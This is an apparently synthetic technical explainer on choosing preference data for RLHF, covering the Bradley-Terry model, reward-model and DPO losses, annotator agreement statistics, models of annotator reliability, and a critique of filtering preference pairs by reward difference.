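# Selecting preference data for RLHF using Bradley-Terry probabilities and annotator agreement

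## How comparisons between responses become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people can pick the better of two replies, even though nobody can write a formula for a good poem or a helpful reply. RLHF uses many such choices to learn how to give replies a numerical score, called the reward, and then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and other developers soon adopted it.

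For some pairs of replies, nearly every reader would pick the same one, but for others the choice is close to a coin toss, and a second reader might well reverse it. Developers therefore have to decide which comparisons to train on and how far to trust each label. The Bradley-Terry model, the formula at the centre of RLHF, is directly relevant to that decision because it assigns a probability to every comparison.

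### The pipeline

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. The recipe starts from a language model that already follows instructions and proceeds as follows.

1. Developers give the model a prompt and sample two or more responses.
2. An annotator reads the responses and marks the better one. The prompt, two responses and the label together make a preference pair. The response the annotator picked is the chosen one, the other the rejected one.
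3. Developers train a reward model on these pairs. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer on top, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response.
4. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes responses to further prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, since the reward model is only reliable on responses resembling those it saw in training.

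For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts in the third step and 31,000 in the fourth.

In 2026 developers combine preference-based rewards with automatic checks such as tests for code, and the reward model is often generative, meaning it writes out an assessment before it scores. NVIDIA trained a chat specialist this way with newly collected preference data in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced single-score reward models with a generative one that needs few human annotations. Generative reward models can learn from the same human comparisons, as NVIDIA's did in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), so the choice of pairs matters for them too.

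### The Bradley-Terry formula

Suppose each response $i$ has a positive strength $s_i$. The Bradley-Terry model states that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. A response of strength 3 beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so the usual practice is to write $s_i = e^{r_i}$ and let the reward $r_i$ be any number at all. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives the second form:

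$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The result is the preference probability $p$, the chance that a randomly drawn annotation of the pair favours response $i$.

| Reward difference | Ratio of strengths | $p$ for the higher-scored response |
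|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 54.60 | 0.98 |

The curve is steepest around a difference of 0. Going from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, while going from 2 to 4 adds only 10. Pairs near the top of the table are close, and those near the bottom are clear. At a difference of 1, more than a quarter of labels should favour the lower-scored response even if every annotator is careful. A label that goes against the reward model is therefore weak evidence of a mistake on a close pair, and much stronger evidence on a clear one.

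The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding the same constant $c$ to both multiplies every term of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. The constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by some function of the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences. So a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. The useful quantity is the margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, which is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label.

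Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to rate players from tournament results. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927. In his model, each item produces an impression whose strength varies between occasions according to a normal distribution, and the item with the stronger impression wins. If the difference between impressions follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available.

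### From labels to a training loss

Training a reward model means finding parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a pair with margin $m$, the model gives the observed label probability $\sigma(m)$. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximisation into minimisation, which leaves the standard loss for $N$ pairs:

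$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_n)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin $m$ is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the label is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $-(1-\sigma(m)) = -0.31$. If the two scores could be adjusted directly, a gradient step of size 0.5 would raise the chosen response's score to about 1.36 and lower the rejected one's to about 0.24, increasing the predicted probability to 0.75.

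If the annotator had picked the other response, the margin would be $-0.8$, the loss 1.17, and the slope $-0.69$. This label would move the scores more than twice as far as the agreeing one did. At a margin of $-4$, the slope is $-0.98$, close to its maximum size of 1. The loss therefore gives the most influence to the labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability, which helps if the reward model is wrong but does harm if the label is wrong.

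Single labels pose a further difficulty. If many annotators judged the same pair and a share $p$ of them favoured response A, the average loss would be lowest when the model's predicted probability for A equalled $p$, at a reward difference of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If three in four favoured A, that difference would be 1.10. With one label, the share is 0 or 1, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the margin, the reward difference in favour of the chosen response, grows. Short training and other pairs with similar content limit the margin. Lambert notes that most developers pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

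### The penalised policy and DPO

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the starting model. The last step of the pipeline maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

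This problem has an exact solution. Divide by $\beta$ and change the sign, and the task is to minimise the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible responses. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes those terms add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. The quantity to minimise is then the divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy cannot affect. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide, and so the best policy is

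$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It is the starting policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. For the pair above, with a reward difference of 0.8, the odds of the better response over the worse one increase by a factor of 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and nearly 3,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Modest errors in the reward can therefore cause very large differences in behaviour. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a selection rule that increases the scale of the rewards also weakens the penalty.

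In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry ignores anything that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the loss for a preference pair, with $y_c$ chosen and $y_r$ rejected, yields direct preference optimization (DPO):

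$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

DPO trains the policy on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as a reward, and researchers call it the implicit reward. The implicit margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. An explicit margin comes from the scores of a separately trained reward model.

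DPO's implicit reward is easy to confuse with a reward model's score, but it measures how far training has shifted the policy, so it is zero for every response before preference training starts. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training moves the log-probability of the chosen response from $-42$ to $-40$ and that of the rejected one from $-38$ to $-41$. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and $-0.3$, and the margin between them is 0.5. If the log-probabilities had ended at $-43$ and $-44$ instead, the margin would still be 0.5, but the policy would have become less likely to write either response. According to Lambert, DPO often lowers both probabilities, the rejected one by more. The implicit margin can therefore look good even while the policy is drifting towards responses that nobody compared.

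### What the model assumes

Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, which leads to a testable prediction. If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.73, then A must beat C with probability 0.88. People who weigh accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next may not fit this prediction. They may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that single scores cannot reproduce.

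The loss also treats labels as independent draws, but InstructGPT's labels were not independent. Its annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs that shared responses and an annotator. OpenAI found that shuffling these pairs into the dataset made the reward model overfit, so it kept all pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses. Lambert points out that annotators' preferences may also drift over a long session.

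Finally, the model gives each response a single reward for all annotators. If half of the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, a short and a long answer will have a preference probability of one half, the same as two answers that nobody can tell apart. The formula cannot distinguish these cases, though a developer might want to treat them quite differently.

### What to do with a doubtful pair

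A hundred labels per pair would remove much of the difficulty, because the share of votes would be a good estimate of $p$, but most preference datasets hold one binary label per pair. Even when annotators grade the strength of their preference, for instance on a five- or eight-point scale, developers usually keep only the direction. Meta used the grades for Llama 2, requiring a larger margin where the preference was stronger, but dropped the margin term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

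A single binary label doesn't show whether $p$ is 0.55 or 0.98. To find out, a developer can buy more labels, which behave like repeated draws with probability $p$, or estimate $p$ from a model's margin. Using the margin is cheaper but can be circular, because the model judging the labels has often been trained on labels of the same kind.

Once a pair looks doubtful, there are four things to do with it: drop it, flip its label, soften the label, or change its weight. All four fit into one formula. Let $q$ be the target probability for the response labelled as chosen, and $w$ the weight of the pair:

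$$\ell = -w\,\big[\,q\log\sigma(m) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\,\big]$$

Ordinary training sets both $q$ and $w$ to 1. A gradient step moves the margin in proportion to $w\,(q-\sigma(m))$. The table applies this formula to the earlier pair with the contrary label, where the margin is $-0.8$ and the reward model gives the label a probability of 0.31.

| Treatment | $q$ | $w$ | Push on the margin | Margin that minimises the pair's own loss |
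|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep as labelled | 1 | 1 | +0.69 | No finite value; the higher the better |
| Drop | any | 0 | 0 | The pair has no effect |
| Flip the label | 0 | 1 | −0.31 | No finite value; the lower the better |
| Soften the label to 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | +0.39 | 0.85 |
| Halve the weight | 1 | 0.5 | +0.34 | No finite value; the higher the better |

Flipping is the riskiest of these because it replaces the annotator's label with the scorer's, which turns a correct label into an error whenever the scorer is wrong. Dropping a correct label only wastes it. Softening and down-weighting have nearly the same immediate effect in this example, but they differ later in training. A softened label raises the margin only up to 0.85 and pulls it back down if it goes higher. A down-weighted pair keeps raising the margin indefinitely, but more slowly than a pair at full weight. Conservative DPO, a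 variant of DPO, softens every label by the same amount, assuming that a fixed share of them is wrong.

Softening a pair's label to one half trains the reward model to score the two responses equally, whereas dropping the pair leaves their scores to be determined by the rest of the data. Training toward equal scores is right if annotators are evenly split, but harmful if the responses differ in quality and the original label was just careless.

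## Repeated annotation as a binomial process

Suppose a developer shows one pair of responses to $T$ annotators, each of whom independently picks response A with probability $p$. The number of votes for A follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $T$ tosses of a biased coin:

$$P(k \text{ votes for A}) = \binom{T}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{T-k}$$

The usual practice of collecting one label per pair is the case $T=1$. The value of $p$ depends on who the annotators are, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a target population.

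Two annotators agree if both pick A, which has probability $p^2$, or both pick B, which has probability $(1-p)^2$:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2+(1-p)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

In the right-hand form, agreement rises with the square of the preference probability's distance from one half, so it changes little when that probability is near one half. The table also gives the chance that three or five annotators are unanimous.

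| $p$ | Reward difference | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 52% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 68% | 52% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 82% | 73% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 98% | 97% | 95% |

The agreement rate between two annotators is lower than the share of annotators who side with the majority. At $p=0.8$, four in five annotators hold the majority view, but two annotators chosen at random agree only 68% of the time.

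### How many labels a pair needs

The share of votes for A estimates $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. To land within $\delta$ of the true value, a developer needs roughly

$$T = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

labels, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\delta=0.1$, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give 97 labels at $p=0.5$ and 35 at $p=0.9$. At 75% confidence the numbers are still 34 and 12. They take this cost as a reason to filter pairs by reward difference instead. The developer doesn't know $p$ in advance, so a guarantee means planning for 97, and halving $\delta$ to 0.05 raises that to 385.

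Three or five labels are far too few to estimate $p$ precisely. If three out of three annotators pick A, the exact 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from 0.29 to 1. Four out of five gives 0.28 to 0.99, and five out of five gives 0.48 to 1. All three intervals include 0.5, and excluding it takes at least six votes, all for the same response.

Finding out which response most people prefer is easier, at least on clear pairs. At $p=0.9$, a majority of three labels is right 97% of the time. At $p=0.6$, it is right 65% of the time, hardly better than the 60% for a single label. Using five labels raises that only to 68%.

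These probabilities limit how well a unanimity filter can work. If half of the pairs in a dataset are coin flips and half have $p=0.9$, keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree retains 25% of the coin flips and 73% of the clear pairs. About a quarter of the remaining data is still coin flips. Requiring five matching labels reduces that share to about a tenth of the remaining data, but discards 41% of the clear pairs.

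### What a 63% agreement rate leaves open

A few labels per pair give little information about any one pair, but over thousands of pairs they give a precise average agreement rate. Suppose two labels per pair match 63% of the time. Setting $p^2+(1-p)^2$ to 0.63 and solving gives $p \approx 0.755$. The dataset could therefore consist entirely of moderately close pairs, with about three in four annotators favouring the same response in each.

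A dataset in which 26% of pairs are unanimous and 74% are coin flips would also have an agreement rate of $0.26 + 0.74\times 0.5 = 0.63$.

In the uniform dataset, no pair is better than any other, so dropping pairs only wastes data. A developer would do better to buy more labels or soften the existing ones. In the mixed dataset, three quarters of the labels carry no information about which response is better, so a filter that found those pairs could remove them without losing any information.

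A third label per pair does not settle the matter. The chance that three labels match is $1-3p(1-p)$ and the chance that two match is $1-2p(1-p)$. Both depend only on the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.185 in either dataset, so three labels match 44.5% of the time in both. The difference appears with the fourth label:

| Split of four labels | Every pair at 0.755 | 26% unanimous, 74% coin flips |
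|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 33% | 35% |
| 3–1 | 47% | 37% |
| 2–2 | 21% | 28% |

About 500 pairs with four labels each would usually be enough to tell the two apart. A developer about to filter a large dataset could collect these labels at modest cost and learn whether the dataset has many clear pairs.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people clicking at random agree on half of all pairs, so 63% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, rescales the observed agreement $A_o$ by the agreement $A_e$ expected from chance:

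$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

$A_e$ is the sum, over all labels, of the product of the rates at which the two annotators use that label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance. Krippendorff's alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement between labels on the same pair and $D_e$ is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. Alpha allows any number of annotators, missing labels and graded answers.

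If developers randomise the order of the responses, each position wins about half the time, so $A_e$ is one half and kappa is $2A_o-1$. Kappa then rescales the agreement rate without adding information. An agreement rate of 63% becomes a kappa of 0.26 for both the uniform dataset and the mixed one.

Kappa also depends on how the developer codes the labels. Suppose two annotators each pick the stronger of two models on 90% of pairs, and agree with each other on 85%. If the labels are coded as "stronger" and "weaker", chance agreement is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$ and kappa is 0.17. If they are coded as "left" and "right", with the order randomised, the same judgements give a kappa of 0.70. Published kappas are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same coding.

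In many labelling tasks, a low kappa suggests careless annotators or unclear instructions. In preference labelling, careful annotators will also produce a low kappa if the responses are close in quality. Kappa and alpha describe a whole dataset, so we can't use either to choose which pairs to keep.

### Where a middling probability comes from

A $p$ near one half can mean that annotators have opposite tastes, or that each of them finds the choice hard and might answer differently if asked again. Careless annotators, who click without reading, also pull $p$ towards one half, even when one response is clearly better. A soft label suits a hard choice, while opposite tastes may call for separate reward models. Carelessness is a reason to remove the annotator but keep the pair.

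One anonymous vote per person cannot separate these cases, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. Asking the same person twice helps. Let $p_j$ be the probability that annotator $j$ picks A, so that $p$ is the average of the $p_j$. Two different annotators disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. One annotator gives two different answers with probability $2p_j(1-p_j)$, which averages to $2p(1-p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$. Subtracting gives

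$$\text{disagreement between annotators} - \text{disagreement within annotators} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_j)$$

The right-hand side measures lasting differences between annotators. It is zero if they all have the same probability of choosing a given response, and one half if they split evenly into two groups that always choose opposite responses. The identity also holds on average over many pairs, so a developer can apply it to a sample. If different annotators disagree on 37% of pairs, and individuals contradict themselves on 20% when they label the same pairs again, lasting differences account for 17 of the 37 percentage points.

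The derivation assumes that the two answers are independent given the annotator. Annotators who remember their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes uncertain preferences look stable. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand response also looks consistent, unless the developer swaps the order the second time. On any single pair, random clicking looks the same as uncertainty, and the developer can detect it only from the annotator's answers on pairs where one response is clearly better.

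Repeated labels from one judge don't show how the rest of the population would label a pair. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 label 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the largest reward differences, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on more than half, yet its answers matched the original human labels only 83% of the time.

Forced choices also hide ties, because an annotator with no preference must still pick one. Letting annotators abstain shows how often this happens. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule for deciding whether to remove noise, personalise or ask further questions did little better than chance with 512 anonymous binary labels per pair. It became reliable only with both repeats and abstentions.

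### Models of annotators

Several extensions of Bradley-Terry build these explanations into the probability of a label. Below, $d$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B.

| Model | Probability that annotator $j$ picks A | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error rate | $\varepsilon/2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(d)$ | Many comparisons that share responses or features; no annotator identities |
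| Dawid and Skene | $\rho_j$ if A is truly better, $1-\rho_j$ if B is | Annotator identities and several labels per pair |
| Crowd-BT | $\rho_j\,\sigma(d) + (1-\rho_j)\,\sigma(-d)$ | Annotator identities and many comparisons per annotator |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | $\sigma(c_j d)$ | As for Crowd-BT |
| Annotator types | $\sum_k v_k\,\sigma(d_k)$, averaged over annotators | Two or more comparisons per annotator, or richer questions |

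The uniform error rate treats a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all labels as random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses it for language models that sometimes pick at random. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, no preference probability can exceed 0.95, so a contrary label on a very clear pair could plausibly be an error. The error rate therefore reduces the influence of contrary labels much more on clear pairs than on close ones. At a margin of $-4$, it reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin from 0.98 to 0.24, compared with 0.69 to 0.59 at a margin of $-0.8$.

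Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 model for categorical labels gives every item a hidden true label and every annotator their own error rates. The fitting procedure estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, re-estimates the labels with more weight on the better annotators, and repeats. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) applies the same idea to comparisons. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two who are right 60% of the time pick B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are $9/(1.5\times1.5)=4$, so A is the better response with probability 0.8 even though most of the annotators picked B. The model is weaker for preference data because it assumes every pair has a true label. Careful annotators split on close pairs, so anyone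 who happens to receive many of them will look unreliable.

Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids this by combining annotator reliability with a reward difference for each pair. A reliability $\rho_j$ of 1 gives ordinary Bradley-Terry, 0.5 gives random answers, and 0 gives systematically reversed answers. The scaled version instead multiplies the reward difference by the annotator's sensitivity $c_j$. For an annotator with $\rho_j=0.9$, Crowd-BT predicts a 10% error rate even on the clearest pairs, which fits someone whose attention sometimes lapses. The scaled model fits someone who misses subtle differences but gets obvious ones right. With $c_j=0.5$, the probability of choosing the higher-reward response is 0.62 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.98 at a difference of 8.

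Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that doubling every reward and halving every $c_j$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer must fix the scale by convention. Reversing the signs of both has no effect either, so the developer must also assume that most annotators are better than random.

How much these parameters help depends on the annotators. Shejole and colleagues tested several such models on 250,249 judgements of which of two faces is older. The collectors had already removed annotators who failed test questions, and accuracy rose only from 79.0% with plain Bradley-Terry to 79.2% with the best alternative. On 11,763 comparisons of the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.0% to 70.0%. The advantage was much larger when simulated spammers made up as much as 44% of the annotators. The models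 also need enough comparisons from each annotator. When the researchers spread 25,000 simulated comparisons over 8,000 annotators instead of 500, every method got worse, and Crowd-BT declined faster than their own scaled model.

In those tests, the same faces and passages recur in many comparisons, so their scores can be estimated precisely. A language model's response often appears in only one pair, which is too little data for this. The solution is to compute $d$ with a learned reward function and fit reliability and rewards together, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) does for reinforcement learning from several experts.

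### Users as annotators

Chatbot users who pick between two replies supply plenty of labels, with no quality control. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate how attentive each user is from the formula

$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks A}) = \tfrac12 + \eta_j\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\eta_j$ runs from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. Substituting $\eta_j = 2\rho_j-1$ and $p=\sigma(d)$ turns this into Crowd-BT without the reversed annotators, so the model of annotator quality is essentially the same.

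The estimation differs because it ignores the content of the responses. The two replies come from models of unequal strength, and the only evidence about a user is how often they pick the stronger one. If attentive users would pick it 74% of the time, a user who picks it 50% of the time is probably clicking at random. The benchmark rate for attentive users has to come from a source other than the user's choices, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if the benchmark is 60%, or have $\eta_j=0.2$ if it is 100%. Cai and Li propose estimating the benchmark from a few tens of expert labels.

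The experiments used fifty labels per user, which give only a rough estimate of $\eta_j$. For a fully attentive user, the binomial formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.5 with a benchmark of 0.74 and 0.08 with a benchmark of 0.98. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the win rate of a DPO-trained model over its starting point from 60% to 64% at a benchmark of 0.74, but did not raise it when both replies came from the same model. The users were simulated to follow the formula exactly, so the results do not show how well it describes real people. An attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style would be scored as inattentive.

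### Annotators of different types

The formula for annotator types lets each type $k$, with population share $v_k$, have its own rewards. It cannot be fitted in general if each annotator supplies only one binary comparison. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with two equal groups whose rewards are opposites. Since $\sigma(d)+\sigma(-d)=1$, every pair has an overall preference probability of one half, so even with more annotators the data would look the same as if everyone chose at random.

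A choice among three responses can distinguish two groups with opposite preferences from people choosing at random. Suppose one group gives a short, a medium and a long answer rewards of 3, 0 and $-3$, and the other group reverses them. The medium answer would win about 5% of the time, compared with a third if people chose at random. Chidambaram and colleagues show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of types if rewards are linear in known features and the responses are varied enough. In their test with simulated personalities, three-way choices gave 58% accuracy on each of two exactly opposite personalities, compared with 51.5% and 55% from binary choices. Training on the true types gave 76% and 77%, so three-way choices left most of the gap.

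Binary comparisons can be enough to identify the full distribution of preferences among annotators if the developer records who made each one. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per annotator are enough, as is one comparison with a grade for strength of preference. Their proof also assumes that rewards are linear and that pairs of responses can differ in any direction the developer wants to test. Learning one person's rewards, rather than the population's distribution, takes many more comparisons. The result is still a reason to keep annotator identifiers, which are easy to retain but typically missing from preference datasets.

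Without identifiers, a mixture can still fit well if the same items recur often enough. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four orderings of a fixed set of items from simulated repeated comparisons, though accuracy fell with five. This method would also fail with two equal and opposite orderings.

Even an exact $p$ for every pair would not measure how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which 90% of annotators slightly prefer response B, with a reward of 1 against 0.5 for A. The other 10% find B offensive and give it a reward of $-10$, against 0.5 for A. The preference probability for B is 0.56, but its average reward is $-0.1$ and A's is 0.5. A filter that drops close pairs would discard this one, and majority voting would label B as preferred.

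## The mathematical case for keeping clear pairs

If labels on clear pairs are more trustworthy than labels on close ones, a developer could keep the clear pairs and drop the rest. Lin and colleagues argue for this on the grounds that a single label distorts the training loss least on clear pairs. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that labelling errors make the learned rewards too small, and that selecting clear pairs makes them larger again. Lin and colleagues' derivation fails at a specific step, and Deng and colleagues' holds only under certain conditions, but a simpler argument based on mislabelling still works.

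### How one label distorts the loss

Take a pair in which response A has the higher reward by a difference $d$, so that a share $p=\sigma(d)$ of annotators would pick A. If the developer could ask all of them, the average loss would be

$$\ell_{\text{expected}} = -p\log\sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

When the only label is for A, ordinary training uses $-\log\sigma(d)$ instead. At $d=1$, the expected loss is 0.58 but the single-label loss is 0.31, because training on the single label counts a 73% preference as unanimous.

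Lin and colleagues measure the distortion by the mean squared error between the two losses, averaged over the dataset, and arrive at

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}(p)-1)^2\big]\times\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

They assume that $p$ is at least one half for the labelled response. The bracket then gets smaller as the average $p$ approaches 1 and as $p$ varies less from pair to pair. They conclude that developers should train on pairs whose preference probabilities are high and similar.

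To find such pairs, they define the Preference Difference, the absolute difference between the two rewards:

$$\text{PD} = |r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|$$

The developer trains an initial reward model on the whole dataset, computes the Preference Difference of every pair, and keeps the pairs above a threshold. For DPO, the developer uses the two values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ instead of rewards. Lin and colleagues tried this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. With a Llama-2 reward model, keeping the top 60% of pairs raised the average Preference Difference from 1.28 to 1.89 and lowered its variance from 1.13 to 0.93.

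### Why near-ties are not the worst pairs

On a single pair, the two losses differ by exactly $(1-p)d$, because $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$, so the squared error is $(1-p)^2d^2$. The dataset's error is the average of this product over all pairs, but Lin and colleagues' formula multiplies the average of $(1-p)^2$ by the average of $d^2$. That is valid only if the two factors are uncorrelated, and they are strongly correlated because $p$ is a function of $d$.

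Without that step, the conclusion changes. At a tie, $d$ and the error are both zero, since either label gives the same loss. The error then rises to a peak near $d=1.28$, where $p$ is about 0.78, and falls towards zero for very clear pairs. By this measure, moderately close pairs are the worst and near-ties are among the best.

The recommendation of uniform probabilities also fails. A dataset in which every pair has $p=0.741$ has the same average $p$ as one in which half the pairs are ties and half have $d=4$. Under the factorised formula, the mixed dataset's error is 1.00, over 13 times the uniform dataset's 0.074. But the mixed dataset's exact error is 0.0026, nearly 29 times smaller than the uniform dataset's.

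The HH-RLHF figures show the same problem in real data. Filtering raised the mean squared difference, the second factor in the formula, from 2.77 to 4.49. The averages above imply that the dropped pairs had a mean Preference Difference of about 0.37, where the exact error is 0.02. At the kept pairs' mean of 1.89, it is 0.06. Lin and colleagues' filtered data still trained better models than the full dataset, so the improvement probably has another cause.

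Lin and colleagues compute both $p$ and $d$ from the same reward model. The factorisation would be reasonable if $p$ came from the annotator population and $d$ from an untrained reward model whose scores were unrelated to $p$. A reward model trained towards its own predicted probabilities also has nothing to learn, because the negative gradient of the loss with respect to each margin, $q-\sigma(m)$, is zero when the target $q$ equals $\sigma(m)$. The expected loss is a sensible goal only if $p$ is the population's preference probability, which the developer doesn't know.

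### Random labels are right on average

The calculation so far has assumed that the label always favours A. If annotation is a binomial process, as Lin and colleagues say, a share $1-p$ of single labels favour B. A label for A makes the loss too low by $(1-p)d$, and a label for B makes it too high by $pd$. Weighting each by its probability gives

$$-p\,(1-p)d + (1-p)\,pd = 0$$

So the single-label loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. What Lin and colleagues treat as a bias is sampling variance, and the same weighting gives its size:

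$$p\,(1-p)^2d^2 + (1-p)\,p^2d^2 = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

This variance is largest near $d=2.40$, where $p$ is about 0.92. The table compares the variance with the squared error for a label that always favours A.

| $d$ | $p$ | Squared error, label always A | Variance, random label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.072 | 0.197 |
| 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.078 | 0.279 |
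| 2 | 0.88 | 0.057 | 0.420 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.040 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0002 | 0.089 |

A pair with a difference of 4 therefore has a noisier loss than one with a difference of 1. Contrary labels are rare on such a clear pair, but each one changes the loss by 4.

Sampling variance, unlike bias, averages out. With 100,000 independent pairs and an average variance of 0.3, the standard error of the dataset's loss is about 0.0017, negligible next to a typical loss of around 0.5. An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) is consistent with this. It used 300,000 single labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless label. The reward models followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less tightly, and the paper suggests that more samples are needed for the noise to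 average out.

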